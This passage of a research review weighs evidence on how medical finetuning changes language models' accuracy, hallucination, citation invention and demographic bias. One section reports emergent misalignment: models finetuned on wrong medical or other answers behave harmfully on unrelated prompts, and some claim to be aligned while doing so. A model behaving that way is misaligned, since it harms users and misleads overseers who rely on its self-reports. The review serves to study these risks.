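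Most of the early successes involved functions with self-explanatory names, such as "add_data". The model was small and old, and the training set was tiny, so a large medical model would probably do better. But it could still have the same weakness, learning to answer exam-style questions about a new drug but failing when a patient describes a side effect in everyday words.

### Inside medically trained models

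In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) compared medical models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 families with the models they were finetuned from. They fed the models medical articles and recorded which internal units became active. The activation patterns and the weights were very similar before and after medical training.

Small changes to a model's weights can still affect its accuracy. Tanwar and colleagues removed the changes that training had made to the models' weights and retested the models on medical questions. Average accuracy fell from 72% to 25% for the Llama model and from 80% to 74% for the Qwen model, but only from 79.3% to 78.9% for the Phi model. The Phi developers had started from a model that already followed instructions, whereas the Llama and Qwen models learned to do so as part of the training that was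 removed. This may explain much of the difference, in which case the medical part of the training added little to these scores.

Tanwar and colleagues also found that most of the new information was in the MLP layers, which process each word's representation separately. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only these layers, the model learned new facts and lost old ones almost exactly as it did under ordinary training. Medical training may therefore change the model most in the layers where new facts are most likely to interfere with old ones, although neither study tested this directly.

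Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested whether medical training affects a model's vocabulary. They compared the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1. The medical model scored 74.1% and the general one 76.1% at choosing the right definition of a medical term from five options, a gap small enough to be chance. The medical model scored 53.1% and the general one 58.8% at deciding whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon, a task where random guessing would score 50%.

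The medical model was also more overconfident in both tests. In the second, it tended to mistake ordinary words, including "tablet" and "addiction", for jargon. These mistakes accounted for 367 of the 368 items that only the medical model got wrong.

Keng and Sun then split each model's output into contributions from its individual components. Mostly the same components carried the information about jargon in both models, but the medical model gave more weight to a few that made the answer "jargon" more likely. When Keng and Sun adjusted the weights, almost eliminating two of these components, the medical model's score on the second test rose to 56.1%. The same procedure lowered the general model's score by one point. They conclude that medical training had overemphasised existing knowledge about jargon without reorganising it.

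This evidence comes from one pair of models, and the analysis covers only each component's direct effect on the output. Keng and Sun warn that they cannot separate the effect of medical content from other features of UltraMedical's training. They tried to train a controlled version, but it was not good enough to use. A model that recognises jargon may also still give unsafe advice. Still, the overconfidence is worrying, because a confidence threshold cannot block false answers that the model gives with high confidence.

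Medical training may also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. In *Med-HEAL* (2026), the medical model BioMistral was asked to criticise its own answers but often produced unrelated biomedical facts instead. The researchers attribute this partly to its medical training. The model could also process only a limited amount of text at once, so long hospital notes left little room for the instructions. Restriction often relies on telling a model to abstain or to use only certain sources, so it is poorly suited to a model that ignores instructions.

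### How social bias could enter

Medical text associates diseases with particular kinds of patients, often for good reason. Multiple sclerosis, for instance, is more common in women, so more case reports describe women. But models can exaggerate these associations. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, had OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open general-purpose model, write 1,000 case descriptions for each disease. Women made up 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients and 98% of its sarcoidosis patients, compared with about 76% and 64% of real patients in US studies. A chatbot that associates sarcoidosis this strongly with women might overlook it in a man with typical symptoms.

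Ahsan and colleagues used activation patching to find where OLMo represents gender. They ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male", copied the internal values for the word "Male" from one layer, and inserted them while the model was writing about a patient with multiple sclerosis. Patching a single middle layer, with the values at least doubled, made every patient male and left the rest of the description largely unchanged. Race was represented across more of the model and was harder to change.

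Ahsan and colleagues also tested the same method on clinical judgements, using 1,000 hospital records of women with anxiety from which they had removed the gendered words. OLMo predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when they patched in "female" than "male", and 8.25 points more often for "Black" than "white". The racial gap varied widely with the wording of the question. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women than in men, so the gender gap may partly reflect real frequencies.

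Models also seem to use the same internal mechanisms for clinical and everyday associations. When Ahsan and colleagues copied values from a prompt about prostate cancer into sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar workers, "she" became "he" in 25 of 26 sentences. Further medical training could therefore affect stereotypes outside medicine, but they did no training, so their results cannot show whether it would strengthen or weaken those stereotypes.

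Task training can introduce bias through its labels. Suppose a hospital trains a triage model on its nurses' past decisions, and the nurses gave uninsured patients a lower urgency than other patients with the same symptoms. The model that best predicts those decisions will also give uninsured patients a lower urgency. Rewarding accuracy would reinforce the bias, because accuracy here means matching the nurses' decisions. Training on kidney results calculated with the old race-based equation would cause a similar problem. Deleting race from the records may not help much, since Ahsan and colleagues cite evidence that models can infer it from the rest of a clinical note.

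### Bad medical advice can affect unrelated behaviour

Training a model on false answers can teach it false facts and also make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Turner and colleagues (2025) found this harmful behaviour in models trained on bad medical advice, as described in *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned responses 27% of the time when prompted on other subjects.

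Large medical datasets contain errors, so developers could accidentally train a health chatbot on dangerous advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports tests of training models on wrong answers about health and seven other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Training on harmless errors can also cause misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained a recent Qwen model on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. When it was trained on mildly wrong maths answers, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% when it was trained on the most wrong ones. The effect was stronger when the model had given the training answers a low probability before training.

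This could matter when medical guidelines change. A correct update can contradict what a model learned earlier just as much as a false statement does. For example, the race-free kidney equation contradicts the older one that a model may have learned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raise this concern about updates in general, but all the contradictory facts they taught were false, so the risk from true updates is unproven. They also found that, for 11 of 12 false facts, training data that described a coherent world in which the fact was true left the model less misaligned than data that simply told it to assert the fact. Developers might therefore reduce the risk by including the reasons for a new guideline in the training data, rather than drilling the model on its conclusions.

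The format of the training data matters too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that training models on web documents about villains, domination and similar themes did not reliably cause misalignment, but training them on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some narrowly trained models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned, so asking a model about itself is not a dependable check for this damage.

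### What the mechanisms predict

The three kinds of specialisation should differ in their side effects.

| Mechanism | Domain training | Task training | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts interfere with old ones | Likely if much of the material is unfamiliar | Less likely if the task needs few new facts | Does not occur, because the weights stay the same |
| The model guesses | Depends on whether the examples include abstention | Should fall if false answers cost more than abstaining | Should fall if the model follows instructions to abstain |
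| The model learns social associations | May absorb more of them from medical text | May copy unequal treatment from the labels | Keeps those of the base model |
| False answers affect other behaviour | More likely with questions and answers than with documents | Possible if the example answers are wrong | Does not occur through training |

The effect of domain training is the hardest to predict because it can add useful knowledge and cause interference at the same time. An older or smaller base model can gain more from medical text, but more of that text will be unfamiliar to it. A strong recent model should have less interference but also gain less. In either case, a medical model could score higher on exam questions and still give more false answers when it should abstain.

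The effect of task training probably depends heavily on what the developer rewards. If training penalises false answers more than abstentions, the model should hallucinate on fewer questions, but it may also answer fewer. The same reward would not reduce social bias unless the developer also checked the training labels for unequal treatment.

Restricting a model through retrieval can give it a new fact without changing what it has already learned, so this should work best for rare or recently changed information. The model can still misread the document, and its social associations remain. A clinic could fix a chatbot's kidney calculations by giving it the race-free equation, but that would not weaken an association between sarcoidosis and women.

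## Medical models compared with the models they were built from

When older medical models were compared with their base models, medical training usually made little difference to accuracy or reduced it. Newer medical models such as Google's MedGemma tend to beat their base models on exam-style questions. Most of these tests were multiple choice, so they provide little evidence about hallucination. The few comparisons of written answers had mixed results, and the largest covered general science models rather than medical ones.

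### A fair test of medical training

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with their base models on exam-style questions. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), covers ten medical language models and two vision-language models, which read images as well as text. It uses 22 sets of text questions, eight of them about clinical notes, and eight sets of questions about medical images.

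The two models in each pair had the same design and size, and differed only in their medical training. The language models had between 7 and 70 billion weights. They included Meditron and Clinical Camel (both built from Llama 2), OpenBioLLM (from Llama 3) and BioMistral (from Mistral 7B).

Small changes in a prompt's layout can change a model's score considerably, so the researchers chose prompts for each model separately. For each model, they tried all 110 combinations of 11 layouts and ten sets of worked examples on up to 500 practice questions, and kept the one that worked best. If a medical model came with a recommended layout, they used it and varied only the examples.

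They then checked whether each difference could be due to chance. They drew 10,000 random samples from the test questions, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference in accuracy each time. A model won only if the middle 95% of these differences were all in its favour. Otherwise the result was a tie. The table gives the results for the medical models, counting each pair on each question set as one case.

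| Questions | Condition | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | After task training | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | No worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
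| Clinical notes | After task training | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |
| Medical images | No worked examples | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Medical images | Three worked examples | 6.3% | 81.3% | 12.5% |

The medical models did worst on clinical notes when the prompt included three worked examples, losing 17 of 30 cases (56.7%). There were only 30 cases because most of the notes were too long to fit in a prompt with examples. The three question sets that fit used short extracts. One asked whether a statement followed from a sentence in a note, and the other two asked what an abbreviation meant. The result therefore doesn't show how medical models handle a full hospital record.

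In the tests without worked examples, which included the full notes, the medical model Clinical Camel beat Llama 2 70B, the model it was built from, on seven of the eight question sets. Med42-v1, built from the same model, won on six, with no losses. Llama 2 70B had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas both medical models had trained partly on conversations. Jeong and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate the benefit, since the medical models may have learned how to answer a question rather than more medicine.

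Strict marking also explains some of the losses. The researchers marked an answer wrong unless it matched exactly one option. When they instead took the option the model gave the highest probability, the medical models' losses on knowledge questions with three examples fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while their wins hardly changed, at 11.2%. On clinical notes, losses fell from 56.7% to 43.3% and wins rose from 26.7% to 33.3%.

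BioMedGPT-LM was an extreme case. When it was given no worked examples, it lost to the model it was built from on every set of clinical notes, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. But it won on half of them when it could only choose from a list of options. So medical training seems to have damaged some models' ability to give a usable answer more than it damaged their knowledge. This is still a serious fault in a chatbot, because patients don't supply a list of options with their questions.

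Jeong and colleagues also trained both models in each pair on examples of the test questions. The medical models then scored an average of 1.6 percentage points higher on knowledge questions and never scored significantly lower. On clinical notes, the paired models tied in 68 of 75 comparisons. Medical training may therefore help slightly in building a system that answers exam questions, but not one that reads patients' notes.

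All of these figures measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not hallucination. Two models could score the same on every question set and still hallucinate at very different rates.

### How one prompt created apparent gains

Many developers had reported that medical training improved their models, and Jeong and colleagues investigated why their own results differed. Of the nine original reports on these models, six included a comparison with the base model, and none tested whether the differences could be due to chance. The usual practice was to use one fixed prompt for every model. If that prompt suits the medical model better, the base model scores below its real ability, and the resulting gap is wrongly attributed to medical training.

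To measure this effect, the researchers chose the best prompt for each medical model and gave the same prompt to its base model. On knowledge questions with three examples, Clinical Camel's win rate rose from 0% to 54.5% and its loss rate fell from 36.4% to 0%, although neither model had changed. On one set of questions, the two models' best prompts had the same instructions and differed mainly in their punctuation ("\*\*Question\*\*=" for Clinical Camel and "### Question:" for Llama 2) and their worked examples.

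Ignoring chance had a similar effect. LLaVA-Med, a vision-language model, won 12.5% of its comparisons under the statistical test but 62.5% when any gain in accuracy counted as a win. Taking both shortcuts raised the medical language models' overall win rate on knowledge questions asked without examples from 9.0% to 74.2%. A developer who took both could report in good faith that medical training helped in most comparisons.

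Developers can try 110 prompts before they release a chatbot, since they write the fixed instructions that surround the patient's words. Patients don't try that many before asking a question, but a prompt tuned only for the medical model is no closer to what they type.

### Cases the models were unlikely to have seen

Public exam questions may have leaked into the training data, which would inflate a medical model's score. In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) therefore used recent material, including 347 case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) and 140 from *JAMA*. OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30% on the *NEJM* cases, compared with 64% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. OpenBioLLM-70B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored nearly the same, at 74.1% and 74.6%.

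Medical training does not fully explain the large gap between the smaller models. Dorfner and colleagues compared OpenBioLLM-8B with the version of Llama-3-8B that Meta had trained to follow instructions, but according to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-8B was built from the raw version. With a prompt tuned for each model, OpenBioLLM-8B tied with the raw version on most sets of knowledge questions and lost on 31% of them. Dorfner and colleagues also compared BioMistral with a later version of Mistral 7B than the one it was built from.

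The 70B comparison pairs a medical model with its actual base model, and the two did not perform equally on every task. When the models had to list a patient's current problems from a clinical note, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 12.1 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers, while its base model scored 25.4. Word overlap is a crude measure, though. In *When Metrics Disagree* (2026), a model fine-tuned on clinical dialogue beat its baseline on word overlap, but GPT-4, used as a judge, judged the baseline's answers better, including for accuracy.

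LongHealth, one of the tests that Dorfner and colleagues used, comes closer to measuring hallucination. It consists of questions about 20 long, fictional patient records, and one part tests whether a model recognises that the answer is missing from the record. OpenBioLLM-70B scored lower than its base model, and the gap was especially clear on this part. BioMistral also scored lower than the Mistral model. JSL-MedMNX, another medical model made from Mistral 7B, scored higher on the missing-answer part but lower on the rest of LongHealth. Its developer has not disclosed its training data, so there is no way to tell what caused the improvement.

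### Newer medical models do better on exams

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on up to 30 medical benchmarks, leaving out most older medical models because they considered them badly outdated. They ranked models by mean win rate, a weighted measure of how often a model beats the others. On questions with a checkable answer, MedGemma 4B scored 0.378, compared with 0.321 for its base model, Gemma 3 4B. MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, compared with 0.461 for Gemma 3 27B. Warner and colleagues report that these gains held on most benchmarks.

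AntAngelMed, a Chinese medical model with 100 billion parameters, also beat its base model, but the size of the gain is unclear. The paper's text gives a rise from 0.517 to 0.552, while one of its tables has 0.487 and 0.489.

These results are more favourable than those of Jeong and colleagues. Better medical training is one possible reason, but different marking may also have contributed. Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions, so their grader accepted correct answers in several forms. The earlier study had penalised medical models for this. Warner and colleagues also chose one prompt per benchmark rather than one per model, so some of the gains could be due to the choice of prompt.

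In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the developers of MedGemma 4B report uneven gains over the model it was built from. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.1% on MedQA but only from 11.6% to 14.2% on the text questions of MedXpertQA, a harder test that the developers describe as unlike the training data. On college biology, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 70.8%. The model may have improved on the kinds of exam it was trained for without gaining as much general medical ability.

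The largest pair was Baichuan-M3 and Qwen3 235B, both far bigger than any model Jeong and colleagues tested. Baichuan-M3, the medical model, scored slightly lower on questions with a checkable answer (0.598 against 0.603) but higher on open-ended tasks (0.568 against 0.516), which LLM judges graded. Baichuan also rewarded factual accuracy during training, so the comparison reflects both domain training and task training.

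Some newer general-purpose models still did better than MedGemma. Qwen3 14B, which is half the size of MedGemma 27B, scored 0.544 in the same ranking. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern on another group of tests, where MedGemma 4B scored about 17% higher than its base model but the untuned Qwen3-8B had the highest average.

### Written answers and false evidence

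*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared MedGemma 27B with Gemma 27B on a writing task. Models were asked to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Three LLM judges scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the published one. On a sample of 20 meta-analyses, the judges' scores correlated well with those of human experts (0.81, where 1 is perfect). The experts were pharmacists, biologists and health science graduates, not doctors.

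| What the model received | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Title only, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| Abstracts of all the original studies | 2.58 | 2.72 |
| The same abstracts with their findings reversed | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Medical training helped when the models relied on memory. This is the best sign in these studies that it can make written answers more accurate. Most of the benefit disappeared when both models had the right abstracts. When the software had to search for abstracts among thousands of irrelevant ones, the gap between them varied from 0.15 to 0.31. Ha and colleagues conclude that retrieval matters far more than medical training.

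The reversed abstracts test whether a model will reject false evidence. Both models accepted it and wrote fluent but false conclusions, as did every other model in the study. MedGemma's medical training did not protect it, though medical knowledge might have helped it recognise that, for example, a well-established treatment couldn't be useless. Choosing a medical model for a restricted chatbot would therefore not make up for a bad source.

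The scores are not hallucination rates, because a conclusion can score badly for leaving out a finding or being too vague, even if every statement in it is true.

### Invented citations in science models

The most detailed paired test of hallucination comes from general science. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) built SciFactCheck, a set of 2,500 prompts in five fields, one of them the life sciences. They tested 18 models, including seven pairs of a science model and its base model. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph about a concept without looking anything up, then listed references to support it.

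The researchers measured unsupported claims with two programs. One split each paragraph into single claims and checked them against a survey article on the topic, and the other checked them against Google results. To study overclaiming, they compared how assertive the wording was with the probability the model gave its own words. They counted a reference as real if its title closely matched an entry in CrossRef, a large database of publications.

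Their citation score combines accuracy with quantity. If a reply contains *n* references and *v* of them are real, then:

precision = *v*/*n*

recall = *v*/5, or 1 if *v* is more than 5

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 5 is the median number of references across all models and prompts. Abu Ahmad and colleagues included recall so that a model could not get a top score by giving one safe reference. But the score can rank a less truthful reply higher. A reply with two references, both real, scores 0.57, while one with five real and five invented references scores 0.67.

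All seven science models had lower citation scores than their base models. In the table, each cell gives the base model's figure first.

| Base model and science model | Citation score | References per reply | Support from survey article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-7B, SciTulu-7B | 0.059, 0.013 | 1.1, 0.2 | 0.627, 0.632 |
| Tulu-2-70B, SciTulu-70B | 0.300, 0.177 | 5.1, 2.1 | 0.656, 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.250, 0.212 | 8.0, 5.6 | 0.652, 0.598 |
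| Qwen2.5-14B, SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 0.323, 0.278 | 5.7, 5.5 | 0.667, 0.604 |
| Qwen3-8B, S1-Base-8B | 0.274, 0.164 | 12.5, 5.9 | 0.671, 0.605 |
| Qwen3-32B, S1-Base-32B | 0.373, 0.231 | 7.7, 5.7 | 0.660, 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenScholar-8B | 0.400, 0.327 | 9.3, 5.7 | 0.650, 0.628 |

Most of the fall from 0.300 for Tulu-2-70B to 0.177 for SciTulu-70B could be due to SciTulu-70B giving fewer than half as many references, rather than inventing a larger share of them. When a reply has no more than five real references, the formula simplifies to 2*v*/(*n* + 5). Putting the average scores and counts into it suggests that about 30% of the references were real for both models. This is only a rough estimate, since averages hide differences between replies.

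By the same estimate, the share of invented references showed a real decline for S1-Base-32B, from about 31% in its base model to 22%. Its developers had trained it on 170 million scientific papers, but seeing so many real references evidently didn't stop it from inventing them. For SciLitLLM1.5-14B, which gave almost as many references as its base model, the estimated share fell only from about 30% to 27%.

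The results for unsupported claims varied more. Support from the survey article fell in five pairs and did not change significantly in the two Tulu pairs. The researchers ran the Google check on only three pairs. SciLitLLM1.5-7B did worse than its base model, SciTulu-70B did about the same, and OpenScholar-8B did better, even though it had done worse against the survey articles. The two methods often disagreed about the same models, so at least one is unreliable.

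Human checks suggest that the survey method is weaker than the Google method. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the survey method's agreement with human annotators was 0.05, compared with 0.27 for the Google method. The annotators had seen the Google results, which may have favoured that method, and they agreed with each other only moderately (0.30). The reference checker was much more reliable and was correct for 90% of the 115 references that a person also checked.

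As a group, the science models gave lower probabilities to their own words than their base models did, but used slightly more assertive language. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the science models had learned the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. The individual pairs don't fit this explanation very well. The science model was less confident than its base model in the four pairs with 7 or 8 billion weights, but more confident in the three larger pairs. Only SciTulu-7B and S1-Base-8B were both less confident and more assertive than their base models.

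Most of the effects were also small. Dividing the overall difference between the two groups by the spread of their scores gives effect sizes from 0.13 for one measure of unsupported claims to 0.36 for internal confidence, with 0.22 for the citation score. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. With thousands of replies per group, even tiny differences are statistically significant.

The finding about references is the most likely of these to apply to health chatbots. A medical model also trains on papers full of references, and it can't look them up unless the developer adds retrieval. But an encyclopaedia-style paragraph is very different from advice to a patient, and SciFactCheck has no patient records or treatment decisions that a model could get wrong. The models also shared one prompt, so some of the differences between them could be the prompt effects that Jeong and colleagues describe.

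### The missing comparisons

Several recent studies measured hallucination in medical models but did not test the models they were built from. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), three medical models hallucinated on 45% to 57% of questions and Llama 3.1 on 21%, but the medical models were built from older base models. Pan and colleagues found error rates of 64% for medical models and 67% for general-purpose ones, but did not compare each medical model with its own base model. In *CuraView* (2026), an AI detector flagged 29% of the sentences in hospital discharge summaries written by Meditron-7B, but the paper gives no figure for its base model, Llama 2.

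These comparisons therefore support a stronger conclusion about accuracy than about hallucination. Medical training can improve exam scores, as it did for MedGemma, but many developers have done it without measurable benefit. Developers also cannot assume that it will reduce hallucination. OpenBioLLM-70B was worse than its base model at noticing missing information, JSL-MedMNX was better than its own, and MedGemma wrote more accurate conclusions from memory but was just as easy to mislead.

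These pairs are also a biased sample. Researchers need access to both models to compare them, so nearly all the pairs are open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, and many are several generations old. None of the medical models was built from a frontier model, such as the latest GPT, Claude or Gemini.

It is unclear whether medical training would improve today's strongest models. Jeong and colleagues found that, after task training, medical models made from Llama 3 beat their base models less often (on 25% and 50% of question sets) than most of those made from Llama 2 (usually 75%). If that trend continues, medical training would add very little to the strongest models. Warner and colleagues instead predict that it would further improve the best general-purpose models. Results from their largest medical model and its base model support this prediction on open-ended tasks but not on questions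 with a checkable answer.

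## Hallucination benchmarks that rank medical and general-purpose models

General-purpose models usually beat medical ones in hallucination rankings, sometimes by a wide margin. But the models also differ in size, age and maker, so the results don't show that medical training made the medical models worse. Google's MedGemma scores badly in one study and fairly well in another.

### Seven general-purpose models against four medical ones

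In the latest version of their study, Kim and colleagues tested seven general-purpose and four medical models on seven tasks. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones.

The tasks come from the Med-HALT benchmark and are quite unlike the questions patients ask. Three test reasoning, for example by removing the right option from an exam question and checking whether the model picks "none of the above". The other four test memory of the medical literature, for example by asking for a paper's title given its identification number. A small model could fail to recall such arbitrary facts and still give sound advice about a fever.

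To check whether the gap could be due to chance, Kim and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares each of the seven general-purpose models with each of the four medical models, making 28 pairs. The general-purpose model scored higher in 27 of them, and this count is the test statistic, U. The four medical models can occupy 330 different sets of places in a ranking of all eleven, and only four of these sets are at least this lopsided in either direction. That gives a probability of 4/330, which matches the reported p-value of 0.012.

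The paper also gives an effect size of −0.64, which does not fit these numbers. This effect size is usually the share of pairs won minus the share lost, which here is 27/28 − 1/28, or about 0.93. (The sign depends only on which group comes first.) An effect size of 0.64 would mean 23 wins and five losses, with a p-value of about 0.11. The reported p-value matches 27 wins, so the effect size is probably wrong.

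The 27 wins out of 28 cannot be attributed to medical training alone, because the models may also have differed in age. An earlier version of the study included Meditron and MedAlpaca, two medical models from 2023, alongside much newer general-purpose models such as o3-mini.

The study has better evidence about step-by-step reasoning, because it tested the same models with and without such reasoning. Asking for reasoning before the answer significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of hallucination-free answers rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, so its large lead over MedGemma depends partly on the prompt.

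### The remaining errors and the clinician survey

Physicians also checked models' answers about case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. The physicians highlighted each hallucination, named its type and rated its risk from 0 (none) to 5 (catastrophic). In one answer, they marked a false report of an irregular pulse in the emergency department.

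The physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than to missing knowledge. If they are right, training on more medical text may not fix most of these errors unless it also improves the model's reasoning. The proportion could differ for small models, which have more gaps in their knowledge.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians in several countries. They report that 91.8% had encountered a medical hallucination and 84.7% thought hallucinations could harm patients. Neither percentage is a whole number of people out of 70, so some respondents probably skipped these questions. The survey shows that clinicians who use AI are familiar with hallucinations, but it cannot show how often they occur or whether medical models produce fewer.

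### A test where MedGemma did better

Pan and colleagues tested 15 models on 131 prompts from a Stanford project in which an 80-person team had tried to provoke errors. They kept only prompts on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had hallucinated. They defined hallucination broadly, including unsafe advice and failure to follow instructions.

| Model or group | Answers with an error |
|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 65.1% |
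| Qwen3-32B | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.2% |
| Medical models (two) | 64% |
| General-purpose models (thirteen) | 67% |
| Models classed as proprietary (nine) | 62.6% |
| Models classed as open-source (six) | 72.5% |

The paper's headline figure, an average of 74%, is too high to match these group averages, which imply about 67%.

The medical group contained only MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-o1, so its three-point lead is weak evidence about medical models in general. Comparing MedGemma with its base model, Gemma 3, is more useful. MedGemma did significantly better in every category of error, which is some evidence for medical training, although it comes from one pair of models and one set of prompts.

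An automated detector judged the answers, with GPT-4o coordinating seven checkers based on OpenAI's o3. Each checker looked for one type of error, such as false medical facts or invented citations. The detector judged 81.9% of 260 test cases correctly, compared with 93% and 96% for the judges in the study's privacy and HealthBench tests. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the detector scored 0.64 for agreement with physicians, while a version based on Claude models scored 0.37.

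Pan and colleagues corrected the error rates for the detector's known mistakes, which also made the rates less precise. By a rough calculation that treats the two models' errors as independent, the 12-point gap between MedGemma and Qwen3-32B has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so it could be due to chance.

### Why MedGemma's results differ

The two studies' results differ partly because of which models MedGemma is compared with. Kim and colleagues compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and other strong general-purpose models. Pan and colleagues highlight its lead over Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, two open models of similar size. MedGemma still scored below the average proprietary model in their test, so both studies favour the strongest general-purpose models. But the gap was only 2.5 points, compared with 36 points between MedGemma and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Kim and colleagues' study.

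The difficult prompts probably narrowed that gap. Pan and colleagues left out the easier questions, on which a strong model should do best, and every model they tested made errors on more than half of the prompts. The format may also have helped MedGemma. Medical models lose marks for formatting mistakes in exam-style tests, but these mistakes matter less when a detector checks a free-text answer.

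Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B are also reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In this test, reasoning models made slightly more errors than the others (68.7% against 64.7%). They produced more faulty logic and bad citations but fewer unsafe recommendations. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps, but Pan and colleagues compared different models, so something other than reasoning could have caused the difference.

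The benefit may also depend on the task. Warner and colleagues varied how much reasoning OpenAI's gpt-oss models did before answering. More reasoning improved their scores on nearly every benchmark, but not on the Med-HALT questions where the right answer is "none of the above".

### How much size matters

MedGemma comes in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion weights, and larger models tend to hallucinate less. In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) report that the hallucination rate fell from 27.1% for a model with 1 billion weights to 9.3% for one with 70 billion. They name no medical models, so their results concern size rather than specialisation. They also don't identify the 1-billion-weight model, and the smallest model they name in this part of the study has 10 billion.

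In a separate experiment, a Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote questions and answers based on passages from medical textbooks. Medically trained annotators found hallucinations in 19.7% of the 5,543 results. This is about twice the 9.3% rate for answering someone else's questions, but the two tasks are different. Questions phrased in the negative, such as asking which drug is *not* safe, caused more hallucinations than the same questions phrased normally.

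Clinicians then ranked the answers of eight models from best to worst and barely agreed on the order, with agreement between 0.06 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). They agreed more when they only had to label each answer good, okay or bad. The exact order of models in a ranking may therefore mean little, even when doctors judge the answers.

In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, Cao and Peng (2026) compared medical and general-purpose models with the same number of weights, to try to remove the effect of size. They used 1,000 questions about CT, MRI, chest X-ray, ECG (heart tracing) and pathology images. A quarter were ordinary, and the rest were misleading in one of three ways: the image was of the wrong kind, the question contained a hidden false assumption, or the question openly suggested a false claim. The table gives the percentage of questions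 each model answered correctly.

| Model | All | Ordinary | Wrong image | False assumption | False suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.2 | 64.8 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 19.6 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 27.0 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40.3 | 42.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 7.5 | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.0 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 20.0 | 3.6 |
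| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.9 | 62.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 38.0 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 57.1 | 51.2 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 21.2 |

MedGemma-4B scored 14 points below Qwen3-VL-4B on ordinary questions but 72 points below it on questions with a false assumption. Its main weakness was accepting the premise of the question. This matters for a health chatbot because patients often ask questions based on a mistaken belief, such as how long to take antibiotics for a cold.

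Cao and Peng suggest that progress from training on medical data may be "an illusion", because a model can gain knowledge while becoming easier to mislead. Their results don't establish this, because they didn't test MedGemma-4B's base model, which may already have had the same weakness. LLaVA-Med isn't a version of LLaVA-1.5, so comparing those two doesn't isolate the effect of medical training either. LLaVA-Med's scores are also so low that it may have failed to give usable answers to many questions.

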